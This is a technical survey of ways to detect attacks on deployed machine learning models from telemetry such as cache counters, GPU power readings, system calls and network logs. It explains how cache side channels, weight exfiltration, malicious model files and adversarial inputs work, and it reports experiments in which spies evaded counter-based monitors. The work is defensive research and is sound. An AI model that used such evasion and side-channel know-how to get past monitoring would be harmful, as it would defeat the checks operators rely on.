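# Detecting attacks on machine learning models from system-level signals

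## What can be measured while a model runs, and which attacks disturb it

A deployed machine learning model answers requests, such as labeling a photograph or continuing a conversation. While it runs, the computer's hardware and software report measurements of their own operation, called telemetry. Processors count their memory accesses. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic for large models, report their power draw and temperature. The operating system can log every file that a program opens. Engineers collect telemetry mainly to keep services fast and to find faults, but it may also show that somebody is attacking the model.

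Some attacks disturb system-level measurements much more than others. Someone who copies a model's parameters off a server has to move gigabytes through a network card that counts bytes. A photograph altered to fool a classifier goes through the same processing steps as an unaltered one, and any difference in the measurements is small. Most attacks fall between these two, and the route a request takes through the server explains much of the variation.

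### The route of a request

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) divide a service built on a large language model (LLM) into six layers. From bottom to top, these are the infrastructure (the machines), the platform that schedules work across machines, the toolkit of drivers and libraries through which programs reach the GPU, the framework that runs the model, the model, and the programming interface (API) that customers call. The team built such a service on eight rented virtual machines, each with one NVIDIA A100 GPU, and sent it five questions a second, with about 512 tokens (word fragments) in each question and about 256 in each answer.

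A request to the model first reaches a network card. A cloud customer can have the provider keep flow logs, which record which addresses exchanged traffic and how much, but not its content. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, Amazon's cloud service totals each flow over intervals of up to ten minutes by default, or up to one minute if the customer chooses. On its Nitro machines, the interval is always one minute or less. The logs therefore show a two-second burst only as part of a larger total.

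The question then reaches the web service, where a gateway passes it to an available copy of the model. For each request, the service's operator can log the account, the text, the answer and the time taken. LLM operators particularly watch the delay before the first token and the number of tokens per second after it. This log shows what a user asked for more clearly than any other record along the route.

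The serving framework then runs the model, merging requests from several users into one batch to keep the GPU busy. Measurements taken below this point usually describe a batch rather than a single user, which makes it harder to find an attacker. Batching also defeats some methods for finding ordinary faults. Scheinert and colleagues tested two that rely on tracing single requests, and these ranked the faulty component first in fewer than 5% of cases, compared with about 17% for a random guess among six components.

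The model's owner can also record intermediate values inside the framework, such as activations or the scores (logits) from which the model picks its next token. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that this is hard on a busy server because the software fixes its sequence of GPU operations in advance and leaves little memory spare, so a poorly designed recorder slows responses for every user. Measuring timing adds less overhead. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProfInfer*, attach probes to the functions of a running inference engine and report less than 4% overhead. Du, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *LatencyPrism*, describe a system at Alibaba Cloud that monitors each batch using less than 0.5% of processor time and starts a deeper trace, with about 7% overhead, when something looks wrong.

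The framework is an ordinary program, so it must make a system call, a request to the operating system, whenever it needs a file, a connection or a new process. On Linux, eBPF runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can record every such call with its arguments. These records are available to whoever administers the operating system, which on a rented virtual machine is the tenant. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, note that a single command to load a model can trigger thousands of calls from the framework, the GPU software and other libraries, enough to overflow the monitor's buffer. Du and colleagues add that eBPF captures very little of what happens inside a GPU.

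The processor keeps hardware performance counters, registers that count events such as branches or cache misses. (A cache is small, fast memory near the processor, often shared by programs on the same machine.) A server processor can count hundreds of kinds of event, but AWS generally gives tenants the full set only on machine sizes that include a whole processor socket. Attackers can read the counters too. The attack in *Shape and Substance* (2026) relies on default Linux settings that let a program without special privileges read them. Intel processors also keep running totals of energy use through a feature named RAPL, with separate totals for the whole chip package, its cores and the attached memory. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) uses software to read these totals a thousand times a second.

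Most of the arithmetic for an LLM happens on the GPU. NVIDIA provides an interface called NVML for reading its GPUs' power, load, memory, clocks and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) take nine NVML readings once a second and find no measurable slowdown. By contrast, they report that NVIDIA's detailed profiler added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time in an earlier monitoring proposal.

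Published sampling rates for NVML differ, probably because they measure different things. *Bit2Watt* (2026) lists 450 readings a second, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) gives updates at tens of hertz, and *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes a power reading averaged over one second. Software can request a value more often than the hardware refreshes it, and the refreshed value may be an average over the past second, which would be too coarse to separate the short phases of one answer. Utilisation is also a coarse measure. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period, between a sixth of a second and a second, during which at least one program was executing on the GPU, so a chip with most of its circuits idle can read 100%.

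A few instruments work outside the operating system. A server's management controller measures power without relying on the host. It does so at a low rate according to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025), though *Bit2Watt* lists 1,000 readings a second, so the rate presumably depends on the hardware. Power units for whole racks report about once a second. Measurements taken farther from the GPU also lose detail, as in *Bit2Watt*, where the power pattern becomes smoother with distance. Someone with physical access can instead put a probe on the GPU's supply cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* does this with a sampling rate in the megahertz range, which gives one very detailed signal instead of many slow ones.

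No single party along this route can observe everything. A cloud provider can see traffic volumes and power use but usually not the queries. A tenant can see its own system calls but not its neighbours'. A model owner whose model runs on someone else's hardware may have only the query log. The owner of a camera or drone can measure anything physical about the device, including things the company whose model runs on it would rather keep secret.

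### The attacks

Attackers' access varies in much the same way. In *SoK*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) rank attackers from remote API users, through people with administrator rights and people who run programs on the same hardware, up to people who physically hold the device.

A remote user can attack a model in several ways using only queries. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, cites stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, though NIST uses the term more broadly for any attack that extracts information about a model. Privacy attacks try to establish whether a given record was in the training data, or to recover the records themselves. A resource-exhaustion input is a request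 designed to make the server use far more time, energy or memory than usual. NIST calls attacks of this kind energy-latency attacks.

A malicious model file contains hidden code that runs when a victim loads or uses the model, with the same privileges as the loading program. Weight exfiltration is the theft of a model's parameters, which gives the thief the original model rather than an imitation trained on its outputs.

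A co-tenant (another customer's program on the same physical machine) can spy through a side channel, a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about it. The shared cache is the usual example. Memory faults can also alter a model's weights. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a chain in which a malicious prompt exploits a software bug to trigger such accesses, which corrupt the weights. *GPUThor* (2026) presents a Rowhammer attack against GPUs that have error-correcting memory, so such memory is not a complete defence.

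The table below lists the readings each attack should disturb and why. A dash means there is no direct reason for the attack to change that reading.

| Attack | Processor and memory counters | GPU load, power and memory | System calls | Network traffic | Query log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Unusual activations may shift cache misses slightly | Unusual activations may shift power slightly | – | – | The search for a working input may need many near-identical queries |
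| Model extraction | – | High query volume adds ordinary load | – | High query volume adds ordinary traffic | The copy needs many answers from across the model's range |
| Privacy attack | – | – | – | – | The attacker may probe the same records repeatedly |
| Malicious model file | Hidden code adds its own instructions | Load rises if the code mines cryptocurrency | The code must open files, start processes or connect | Stolen data or a remote attacker's commands cross the network | – |
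| Spying by a co-tenant | The spy displaces shared cache contents and causes misses | On a shared GPU, the spy's own work competes for time | – | – | – |
| Memory fault in the weights | Hammering needs constant trips past the cache to memory | On a GPU, waiting for memory holds power below that of arithmetic | – | – | Answers may change once a weight has changed |
| Resource exhaustion | More computation means more instructions and memory traffic | The request occupies the GPU and its memory for longer | – | A short request may draw a very long answer | Time and output length are out of proportion to the input |
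| Weight exfiltration | – | Copying uses the data bus and hardly any arithmetic | The thief must read the weights and open a connection | Very large volumes leave the server | – |
| Physical probe on a cable or near the chip | NO TRACE: the probe only listens | NO TRACE | NO TRACE | NO TRACE | NO TRACE |
| Preparing an attack on one's own copy of the model | NO TRACE: the work happens elsewhere | NO TRACE | NO TRACE | NO TRACE | NO TRACE |

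Some measurements support two of the GPU cells. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) sampled 20 NVML metrics ten times a second, without administrator rights, on NVIDIA L40S GPUs that no one else was using. Continuous matrix multiplication, their stand-in for training, drew 349 watts. A program that accessed memory intensively drew 237 watts at the same 100% utilisation. Simulated copying of weights out of the GPU drew 33.6 watts, less than the idle chip's 44.6. Data bus traffic alone would not have revealed the copying, because it was 603 kilobytes a second, close to the 627 measured during ordinary inference. Each program ran alone under laboratory conditions, and these activities will be harder to tell apart on a server running a mix of real jobs.

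The probe row is based on the distinction in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) between passive attacks, which only observe and are hard to detect, and active attacks, which interfere with the hardware and often leave traces. Cache spying by a co-tenant has elements of both, since the spy wants only to observe but has to disturb the cache to do it.

A filled cell does not guarantee detection either. *(A)iSpy* (2026) plants a trojan in the software that serves a model and looks for it in per-layer statistics: the number of zero activations, the activations' mean, spread and entropy, and each layer's running time. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the attack did not reliably detect it.

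### How to score a detector

A detector usually turns readings into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case (ties count half).

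Precision depends on something that neither rate contains, namely how common attacks are. If p is the share of attacks among all cases, then

precision = (true-positive rate × p) / (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

Suppose a server answers 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. Yet its ROC-AUC is about 0.99 (drawing straight lines through its one operating point), which would look excellent if reported alone. For half of its alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand.

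Rahman and Tajdari report that their detector for hidden training runs has 98.90% recall, 97.39% precision and a 3.06% false-positive rate. The precision is high partly because 867 of their 1,404 recorded runs were training. If one job in a thousand were training, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

Real base rates can be lower still. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 public models and found 41 malicious ones, roughly one in 3,500. That counts only the models their tool caught, so the true number may be higher. A scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 1,450 false alarms on the same models. They also describe an earlier system-call tracer for which 84% of the flagged models were harmless. This means its precision was 16%, not that its false-positive rate was 84%.

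### Unusual behaviour and actual attacks

All of these measures require knowing which cases were attacks. On a live server, many detectors can show only that the machine is behaving unusually, which also happens for ordinary reasons. In some of Benda and colleagues' early runs, supposedly idle GPUs showed 99% load because the cluster had put other users' jobs on them. An attack alarm based on those readings would have been false, even though the load was unusual.

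Ordinary load has the same effect on a larger scale. Du and colleagues explain that a long question normally takes longer than a short one, so a fixed limit on response time causes many false alarms if it is low and misses short requests that have become slow if it is high. Averages can also hide a pause of a few seconds in the middle of an answer, because the mean still looks normal. Their monitor compares the time each batch takes with the time its workload should take. It separates heavy load from underlying faults with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98, but detecting a fault does not establish that there was an attack, since other things can also slow a server down.

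Locating the cause is also difficult. Scheinert and colleagues cut a GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts, which slowed answers but left the utilisation and memory readings unchanged. Of the six fault-finding methods they examined closely, five regularly identified the gateway, where delays became visible, as the source of faults that the researchers had planted in the machines behind it. Someone using those methods to investigate a suspected attack would often start on the wrong machine.

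Evidence is closer to proof when the record contains the harmful act itself. Ali and Case call a model malicious only if loading or running it produces such an act, and they trace each system call to the operation that caused it. One model they caught opened a reverse shell, a connection through which a distant machine can issue commands. There is no innocent reason to open one while loading a model, whereas a GPU at full load and 237 watts may be running a harmless program that spends its time waiting for memory.

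## Processor cache counters and spies on the same machine

A program can time its own memory reads to spy on a neural network that another customer is running on the same processor. A read is quick if the data is in one of the processor's caches and slow if it has to come from main memory. The largest cache, called the last-level cache, usually serves every core on the chip, so one customer's program can push another's data out of it and work out from its own timings which data the other program has used.

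Detectors look for the disturbance that a spy program on the same machine causes in the cache. Researchers disagree about whether the processor's performance counters show this disturbance clearly enough to be useful.

### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Flush+Reload works when the spy and the victim share a piece of memory, for example because both use the same library and the operating system keeps only one copy of it. In the steps Mohammadi and colleagues describe, the spy picks a line in that library and removes it from the caches with the clflush instruction. The spy waits while the victim runs, then times how long it takes to read the line again. The read is fast if the victim used the line in the meantime, because that brought it back into the cache, and slow otherwise. By repeating this with lines from several functions, the spy can record when the victim called each one.

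Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. A cache consists of many sets, and each memory address can go into only one of them. The spy fills a set with its own data (priming), waits, and then times reading the same data back (probing). A slow read means that something the victim used has displaced the spy's data. Prime+Probe is less precise than Flush+Reload because many addresses belong to the same set, but it works on more machines.

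A variant named Flush+Flush times the flush instruction itself, which takes longer when the line is in the cache. The spy never reads the line back, so its own count of cache misses stays low, which makes it harder for some of the detectors below to catch.

### How the cache reveals a network's layers

Most layers of a neural network are computed mainly by multiplying matrices, and programs usually do this with a library such as OpenBLAS or Intel's MKL. The library cuts large matrices into blocks, copies the blocks and multiplies the copies. Larger matrices need more rounds of this, so the number and order of the library calls depend on the size of the matrices. A spy who can see the calls can estimate those sizes and learn a lot about the layer from them.

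Hong and colleagues presented DeepRecon, an early attack of this type, in 2018. Mohammadi and colleagues list it among the attacks that reconstruct a convolutional network (the usual type for images) by watching shared libraries. They also cite Hong's paper for a defence in which the victim adds useless memory accesses to mislead the spy.

In Cache Telepathy, which Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas published in 2020, a spy uses both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe to follow three functions in the matrix library: itcopy, oncopy and kernel. The pattern in which these functions repeat reveals the dimensions m, k and n of a product, where an m × k matrix multiplies a k × n one. These dimensions give the number of neurons in a fully connected layer. To find the filter size in a convolutional layer, the spy also divides the number of columns in the filter matrix by the number of input channels. For example,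 if the filter matrix measures 64 × 576 and the input has 64 channels, each filter has 576 / 64 = 9 weights per channel, so it covers a square of 3 × 3 pixels.

The attack worked through the layers in order and cut the number of possible architectures from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for the VGG-16 network, and from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for ResNet-50. The spy still lacks the weights, so this is much less than stealing the model, but the short list helps someone who wants to build a copy or prepare another attack.

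Removing the shared library does not prevent cache attacks. DeepCache, an attack from 2024, targets networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. It records Prime+Probe traces, finds the points where the pattern changes abruptly, and compares each stretch between those points with a database of known layers. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the compiler's optimisations leave regular patterns that the attack can use.

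Since 2025, some of this work has turned to language models. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *Spill The Beans*, in which Adiletta and Sunar leak tokens through the processor cache, and *I Know What You Said*, in which Gao and colleagues study cache leakage from models that run locally. Language models are an attractive target because they first look up each token in a table with one row per token, so the address they read depends on the text. A spy who can tell which row is in the cache can in principle recover the text. This works only for the parts of a model that run on the processor, and many large models run mostly on GPUs. This research is also at an early stage, and the survey describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as largely unexplored for side channels.

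### From miss counts to an alarm

Each flush or eviction makes the victim fetch a line from memory that would otherwise have been in the cache. A single extra miss would go unnoticed among the victim's usual misses, but the spy has to clear the line before every measurement, so the extra misses continue for as long as the spying does. The spy's own miss count can also rise, because in Flush+Reload the reload misses whenever the victim has not accessed the line, and in Prime+Probe the probe misses whenever the victim has used the set.

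A processor can count only a few kinds of event at once, so anyone building a detector has to choose among them. For *FortuneTeller*, Gulmezoglu, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) had more than a hundred events to choose from, but could count only four at a time on an Intel server chip and three on a laptop chip. They recorded 36 candidates in groups of four while ordinary programs and six kinds of attack ran, and trained a model on each group. They kept hits and misses in the instruction cache, which holds program code, and misses in the last-level cache. The instruction-cache hits revealed Flush+Flush, because its spy runs the flush instruction so often. The last-level misses revealed Prime+Probe and Rowhammer.

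Branch counters performed poorly, with an F-score of about 0.3, even against Spectre, an attack that misleads the processor's branch prediction and then recovers the victim's secrets from the cache. Ordinary programs also use branches heavily. Ahmad (2020), in *Real time Detection of Spectre and Meltdown Attacks Using Machine Learning*, instead treats mispredicted branches as a good sign of Spectre and claims over 99% accuracy. The way they read the counters could explain the disagreement, since Ahmad reads them separately for each process, whereas Gulmezoglu and colleagues add them up across the whole machine, where one program's mispredictions may get lost among those of other programs.

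The detector then needs to read the counters at regular intervals, and shorter intervals can make it less accurate. Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, built a detector that reads the counters of every running process and passes them to a neural network. When it read the counters every 100 milliseconds, it caught all 1,000 attacks in a test and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless runs. At 10 milliseconds it missed 43% of the attacks, and at 1 millisecond it missed 42.3% and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless runs. Kosasih's explanation is that a brief sample gives little information about a program, because every program has short stretches with unusually many or few cache misses.

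FortuneTeller nevertheless takes a reading every millisecond and does well, probably because it analyses 100 readings together. The total time covered by the readings a detector analyses together seems to matter more than the interval between them. The interval is also a poor guide to how soon an alarm will come. Kosasih's detector took a reading every 100 milliseconds but needed up to 300 milliseconds to flag an attack.

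### Watching the suspect, the victim or the whole machine

Many detectors look for the spy itself. Cho and colleagues (2020) monitor all the processes on a machine for one whose cache counts look like an attacker's. Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues rebuilt this detector from its published description in *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* (USENIX Security 2026). The rebuilt version caught every Flush+Reload attack and 99.87% of Prime+Probe attacks, but only 46.3% of Flush+Flush attacks, as expected given how few cache misses Flush+Flush causes.

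Its false alarms were a bigger problem. The detector's false-positive rate was 68.2% when a standard benchmark based on the gcc compiler ran alongside, and 48.7% with a benchmark based on the Perl language. The compiler caused 25 times as many cache misses as the Flush+Reload spy, so a detector that looks for heavy cache traffic will also flag many harmless programs.

CacheShield, which Briongos and colleagues published in 2018, monitors the victim instead. It assumes that a victim not under attack has almost no misses in the last-level cache, and it uses change-point detection to find a sudden, lasting change in that count. The defender doesn't have to know what the spy's program looks like. In tests by Daneshmand and colleagues, again with a rebuilt version, it caught 99.13% of attacks on a victim with a normal workload, at a false-positive rate of 0.28%. On an idle victim it caught only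 15.64%, because a program that reads nothing has no misses to count. A model server would therefore be poorly protected while idle, although a spy learns little from a network that is not running.

FortuneTeller watches the whole machine and tries to predict it. It is a one-class detector whose training data consisted of 10 million readings from ordinary programs. Every millisecond, a recurrent network (a type of neural network for sequences) predicts the next value of the three counters from the last 100 readings. The error is the mean squared difference between the predictions y and the actual readings x:

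e = [(y₁ − x₁)² + (y₂ − x₂)² + (y₃ − x₃)²] / 3

The detector raises an alarm if e stays above a threshold for 50 readings in a row. The server version reached a ROC-AUC of 0.984. It also detected ZombieLoad, which became public after the team had chosen the counters, and this supports the claim that it can detect previously unseen attacks. Reading the counters slowed the server by 3.5%.

Gulmezoglu and colleagues report a false alarm rate of about 0.12% per second on the server. If that rate held all day on a busy machine, it would produce about a hundred false alarms. The detection speed is also uncertain. Fifty readings take 50 milliseconds, but each prediction took 2 milliseconds, twice the interval between readings, so a live version would fall behind unless it skipped some readings or ran faster.

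The same team compared FortuneTeller with four earlier methods, using system-wide readings from ten ordinary programs and seven attacks. FortuneTeller had an F-score of 0.997. CacheShield's method came second with 0.937, with a false-positive rate of 3% and 10% of attacks missed. The other three scored between 0.72 and 0.86. The test put CacheShield at a disadvantage because its designers meant it to monitor one quiet process with almost no cache misses. Across a whole machine, that assumption fails whenever a program starts and loads its data. The results still suggest that a method that works on one process may not work on a noisy server.

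### The case against counters

Some critics, including Das and colleagues in a 2019 systematisation of the field that Kosasih summarises, doubt that the counters are accurate enough for security. Many of the useful events are specific to one processor design, so a detector may not work on a machine with a different processor. The counters also record events from every program that runs on a core, so one program's events end up in another's record unless the monitoring software separates the processes carefully. Errors of only 1 to 5% can spoil a model that relies on small differences between harmless and malicious programs.

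Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied ordinary malware and saw no causal reason why malicious intent should show up in low-level processor events. They blamed earlier successes on unrealistic experiments. Their objection is weaker against cache spies, since flushing the cache does cause misses, but spies are still hard to detect because so many other things cause misses too.

Kosasih reviewed 48 papers on detecting cache attacks with counters and found that none properly evaluated accuracy, overhead, speed and resistance to evasion. Only eight tested their detector against an attack modified to evade it. He also requested the code for 46 papers. Thirteen groups sent it, and only two of those programs worked.

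Some of his standards are strict. For example, he gives full marks for accuracy only to papers that report no false alarms, but whether a test produces any depends as much on its size as on the detector. His own test produced none in 1,000 harmless runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

The evasion experiment is harder to dismiss. Kosasih hid a Flush+Reload attack in the most frequently called function of a version of the gcc benchmark. Each call had a small chance of running a short piece of the attack, and otherwise the program went on compiling. He tested this against his own detector and two others, by Payer (2016) and by Depoix and Altmeyer (2018).

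Kosasih's detector and Payer's had caught every plain Flush+Reload attack, but both missed every hidden one. Depoix and Altmeyer's detector flagged all the hidden attacks, but it also flagged every attack-free run of the benchmark. When Kosasih retrained his detector with hidden attacks among the examples, it began to flag every harmless run too, because it could not distinguish the two kinds of run from their counter readings. This fits with the false alarms that gcc caused in Cho and colleagues' detector, since a program with as many cache misses as gcc can easily hide those of an attack.

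Hiding slows the attack, but not prohibitively. When the attack ran in one call out of 10,000, it collected enough data for a private key in under six minutes. At one call out of ten million, this took about 18 hours. Kosasih's detector caught neither version, and the attack correctly recovered 436 of the key's 459 bits.

A spy who checks the cache only rarely to avoid detection could probably still work out a neural network's layers, because they stay the same from one request to the next and can be pieced together over many. The text of a conversation passes through the model only once, so the same spy would miss most of it. Hiding this way should therefore be a much greater handicap for someone trying to steal tokens.

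All three detectors in this experiment classify running programs by their counts, and Kosasih did not test one that monitors the victim. He reports that Jiang, Soriente and Karame (2022) studied that case. Their attacker extracts as little as one bit from each run of the victim and repeats the run many times. They argue that any tool that monitors the victim's performance is likely to miss this attack. However, they assume an attacker more powerful than a co-tenant, one that can restart the victim at will and even manipulate the counters.

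Kosasih also showed that a test can easily understate how much a detector slows other programs. His own detector slowed a file-compression benchmark by 3.4% when the operating system was free to put the two on different cores, and by 51.7% when they shared a core. Figures such as FortuneTeller's 3.5% are therefore hard to compare without knowing which core each program ran on.

### A tenant that probes its own memory

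The argument over counters makes little practical difference to many cloud customers, because they cannot read them. Daneshmand and colleagues state that AWS disables counters on shared machines because of the security risk. Their source dates from 2017 and the details may have changed, but customers who share machines, and so are most exposed to spying from others on the same machine, are still the least likely to have the counters.

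Their system, PDM, does without them and instead uses the spy's own technique to detect the spy. It runs as an extra thread inside the victim's process, so it shares the victim's memory, and it checks the addresses a spy would want to watch. To find evictions, it reads an address, waits, and reads it again. The second read should be fast, and a slow one means something has pushed the line out of the cache. To find Spectre, which loads data instead of evicting it, PDM flushes an address, waits, and then reads it. A fast read means someone has fetched the line since the flush.

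The victim's normal work and its neighbours' load can produce the same signs as an attack. PDM therefore runs one more thread that detects when the victim is using its secrets legitimately, and another that measures how busy the last-level cache is. A small transformer model takes all these measurements as a time series. If every probe gives the expected result, PDM skips the model, which avoids most of the overhead.

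Detection uses a fast and a slow version of the model. The fast version reacts within about 7 milliseconds by starting a harmless countermeasure, such as loading extra lines into the cache to confuse the spy. The slow version examines more data and either confirms the attack or cancels the countermeasure.

On the team's own server, the fast model caught at least 99.72% of each type of attack, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.13%. On AWS Fargate, a service where customers share machines, the figures were 98.63% and 0.83%. The researchers left Prime+Probe, the attack that needs no shared memory, out of the Fargate tests to avoid disturbing other customers.

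During 12 hours without attacks, the fast model had a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Because it makes about 100 decisions a second, that is still a false alarm about every 50 seconds, or more than 1,700 a day. The slow model raised almost no false alarms. PDM would be hard to use if it had to alert someone each time the fast model reacted.

The overhead figures are more convincing than most because the team ran PDM on the same hardware thread as the victim, a demanding setup that Kosasih recommends. The Perl benchmark ran 2.47% slower, compared with 9.5% when the model ran on every batch of probes. For encryption programs with less than 8 KiB of sensitive memory, PDM used at most 0.4% of processor time.

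PDM was also better at detecting slow attacks. Cho and colleagues' detector caught no Flush+Reload attack slowed down 32 times or more, and CacheShield began to miss attacks at about that point. PDM's fast model began to perform worse at a slowdown of 128 times, and its slow model declined less. Daneshmand and colleagues consider such slowdowns impractical for an attacker. Kosasih's experiment suggests otherwise, since his 18-hour attack took nearly 200 times as long as his six-minute one and still obtained the key. However, he spaced out short bursts, which may not be the same as slowing down every step. Hiding the spy inside a compiler should not alone fool PDM, because the victim loses its cache lines whatever else the spy's program is doing.

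PDM also cannot detect attacks that leave the victim's cache contents unchanged, which the team says include Rowhammer. Someone has to tell it which addresses are sensitive. One probing thread can cover up to 512 KiB, but accuracy stayed near 100% only below 256 KiB.

### Tests with neural networks

None of these detectors has a reported test in which the spy was after a neural network. The table shows what the victims were.

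| Detector | What it watches | Victim in the tests | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | All processes, looking for a spy | Cryptographic code | Daneshmand and colleagues |
| CacheShield | The victim's cache misses | Cryptographic code | Daneshmand and colleagues |
| FortuneTeller | The whole machine | Arbitrary memory blocks and planted secrets | Gulmezoglu and colleagues |
| Kosasih's detector, and those of Payer and of Depoix and Altmeyer | Running programs | GnuPG decryption, plus a Spectre demonstration | Kosasih |
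| PDM | Chosen addresses in the victim's memory | AES and RSA encryption; a web server, a database and a remote-login program for Spectre | Daneshmand and colleagues |

Mohammadi and colleagues note that most runtime detectors have focused on cryptography, and they expect the principles to carry over readily to machine learning. There is some reason to doubt this for detectors that count misses. Encryption code is small and fits in the cache, so its normal miss count is close to zero. A neural network with more weights than the cache can hold has to fetch them from memory again for every answer, so it produces large numbers of misses with no spy present. In that respect it resembles the compiler that caused so many false alarms. (Researchers have used the same counters to judge whether an input to a model is malicious, but there the network's own activity is the signal, while here it is noise.)

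Probing looks more promising against a spy who wants the architecture. Cache Telepathy watches a few functions in a matrix library, and a thread like PDM's could check the few cache lines involved. But the network would call the same functions constantly, and PDM was less accurate when the victim was busy. At the highest load, its fast model caught 96.4% of attacks on AES, even with the correction for the victim's own activity.

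Protecting a language model's tokens would be harder. A table with 100,000 rows needs at least 100,000 probes to cover every token, but PDM can fit only about 8,192 into one waiting interval. A tenant could check a sample of the rows instead. This might reveal a spy who watches the whole table, but would probably miss one watching for a few particular words.

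## Recognising adversarial inputs from counters, power and radio emissions

An adversarial example goes through the same processing steps as an ordinary input, and only the numbers in those steps differ. Several research teams have tried to recognise adversarial examples from how these numbers affect the hardware.

Detectors that use counters, power or radio emissions work only if an altered input activates different neurons from an ordinary input that gets the same answer. The different activations must then change which data the chip moves and how many of its bits switch between 0 and 1. Those changes must affect something measurable, such as the number of cache misses, the current the chip draws, or the weak radio waves it gives off when its current changes. Some of these steps have much better evidence than others.

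### From altered pixels to measurable signals

An adversarial example has to change the values in the network's last layer, since these determine the answer. The network's activity also differs from its activity on ordinary images with the same answer. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) presents a detector that uses such a difference by following activation values from layer to layer. In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sandal that an attack makes a network classify as trousers. They map the parts of the picture the network responds to. The map for the altered sandal does not resemble the map for real trousers, and it differs more from the map for an ordinary sandal in deeper layers.

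The evidence that data affect power and emissions is stronger. A circuit uses energy when a bit changes, so its current depends partly on the numbers it is processing. Attackers have used this to recover encryption keys for more than twenty years. In *EM-X-DL*, Danial, Das and colleagues (2020) used radio emissions to attack AES encryption on an 8-bit microcontroller, with over 90% accuracy from a single recording.

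Neural networks leak data in the same way. The attack in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses emissions to recover text from language models running on small devices. For one dataset, the researchers made 2,415 recordings for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV". They placed each word in the same prompt, and a hardware signal marked when the relevant computation began. Recordings from everyday use would be much harder to align.

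The evidence is weakest for cache events. An ordinary matrix multiplication reads the same weights from the same addresses whatever the input values are, so an altered picture could change the chip's power draw without adding any cache misses. The counts can depend on the input if the software skips zeros or takes different branches for different values. A detector based on counters needs some effect of this kind, whose strength will vary with the software that runs the model.

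Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, tried to observe activations and power in the same experiment. They ran a small network that reads handwritten digits on a microcontroller, a cheap low-power chip of the sort found in sensors and appliances. They altered images of 0 so that the network read them as 6, and made 100 such images with each of three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's error L:

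x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within a limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

For each image, the researchers recorded the activations of the ten neurons in the last layer and the chip's power consumption while it computed that layer. Both were more unusual for the altered images than for ordinary zeros, with a clear gap on each measure.

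However, the two measures use different references. Paul and Zuzak compared the activations of an altered zero with those of ordinary zeros, but compared its power with that of an ordinary 6, because the network classified it as a 6. A genuine 6 would also have activations far from those of a zero. The experiment therefore shows that successful attacks occur together with unusual power, but not that unusual activations cause it.

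### Counters in AdvHunter

*Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?* (Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani, 2020) examines the question in its title. *AdvHunter* (Alam and Maniatakos, 2024) presents a detector for people who use someone else's model and receive only the predicted class, without the scores behind it.

AdvHunter reads the processor's performance counters while the network handles an input, and uses a Gaussian mixture model to judge the readings. A mixture of this kind gives the probability density of a reading x as a weighted sum of bell curves:

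p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, σ_K²)

Here each curve N has its own mean μ and variance σ², and the weights w add up to 1. Several curves fit better than one if ordinary inputs produce readings around several typical values. Such a detector can fit the curves to readings from ordinary inputs that received a given label, then flag a new input with that label if p(x) is very low.

Paul and Zuzak list AdvHunter's accuracy as 98.74% and note that it needs no examples of attacks for training. But accuracy alone does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of harmless and adversarial inputs, 98.74% could go with any false-positive rate from zero to about 2.5%. As with the cache-spy detectors, a result from a quiet machine may also not hold on a busy one. (A 2021 study from Florence that used readings from the GPU driver reached a much lower accuracy.)

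### Radio emissions in EMShepherd

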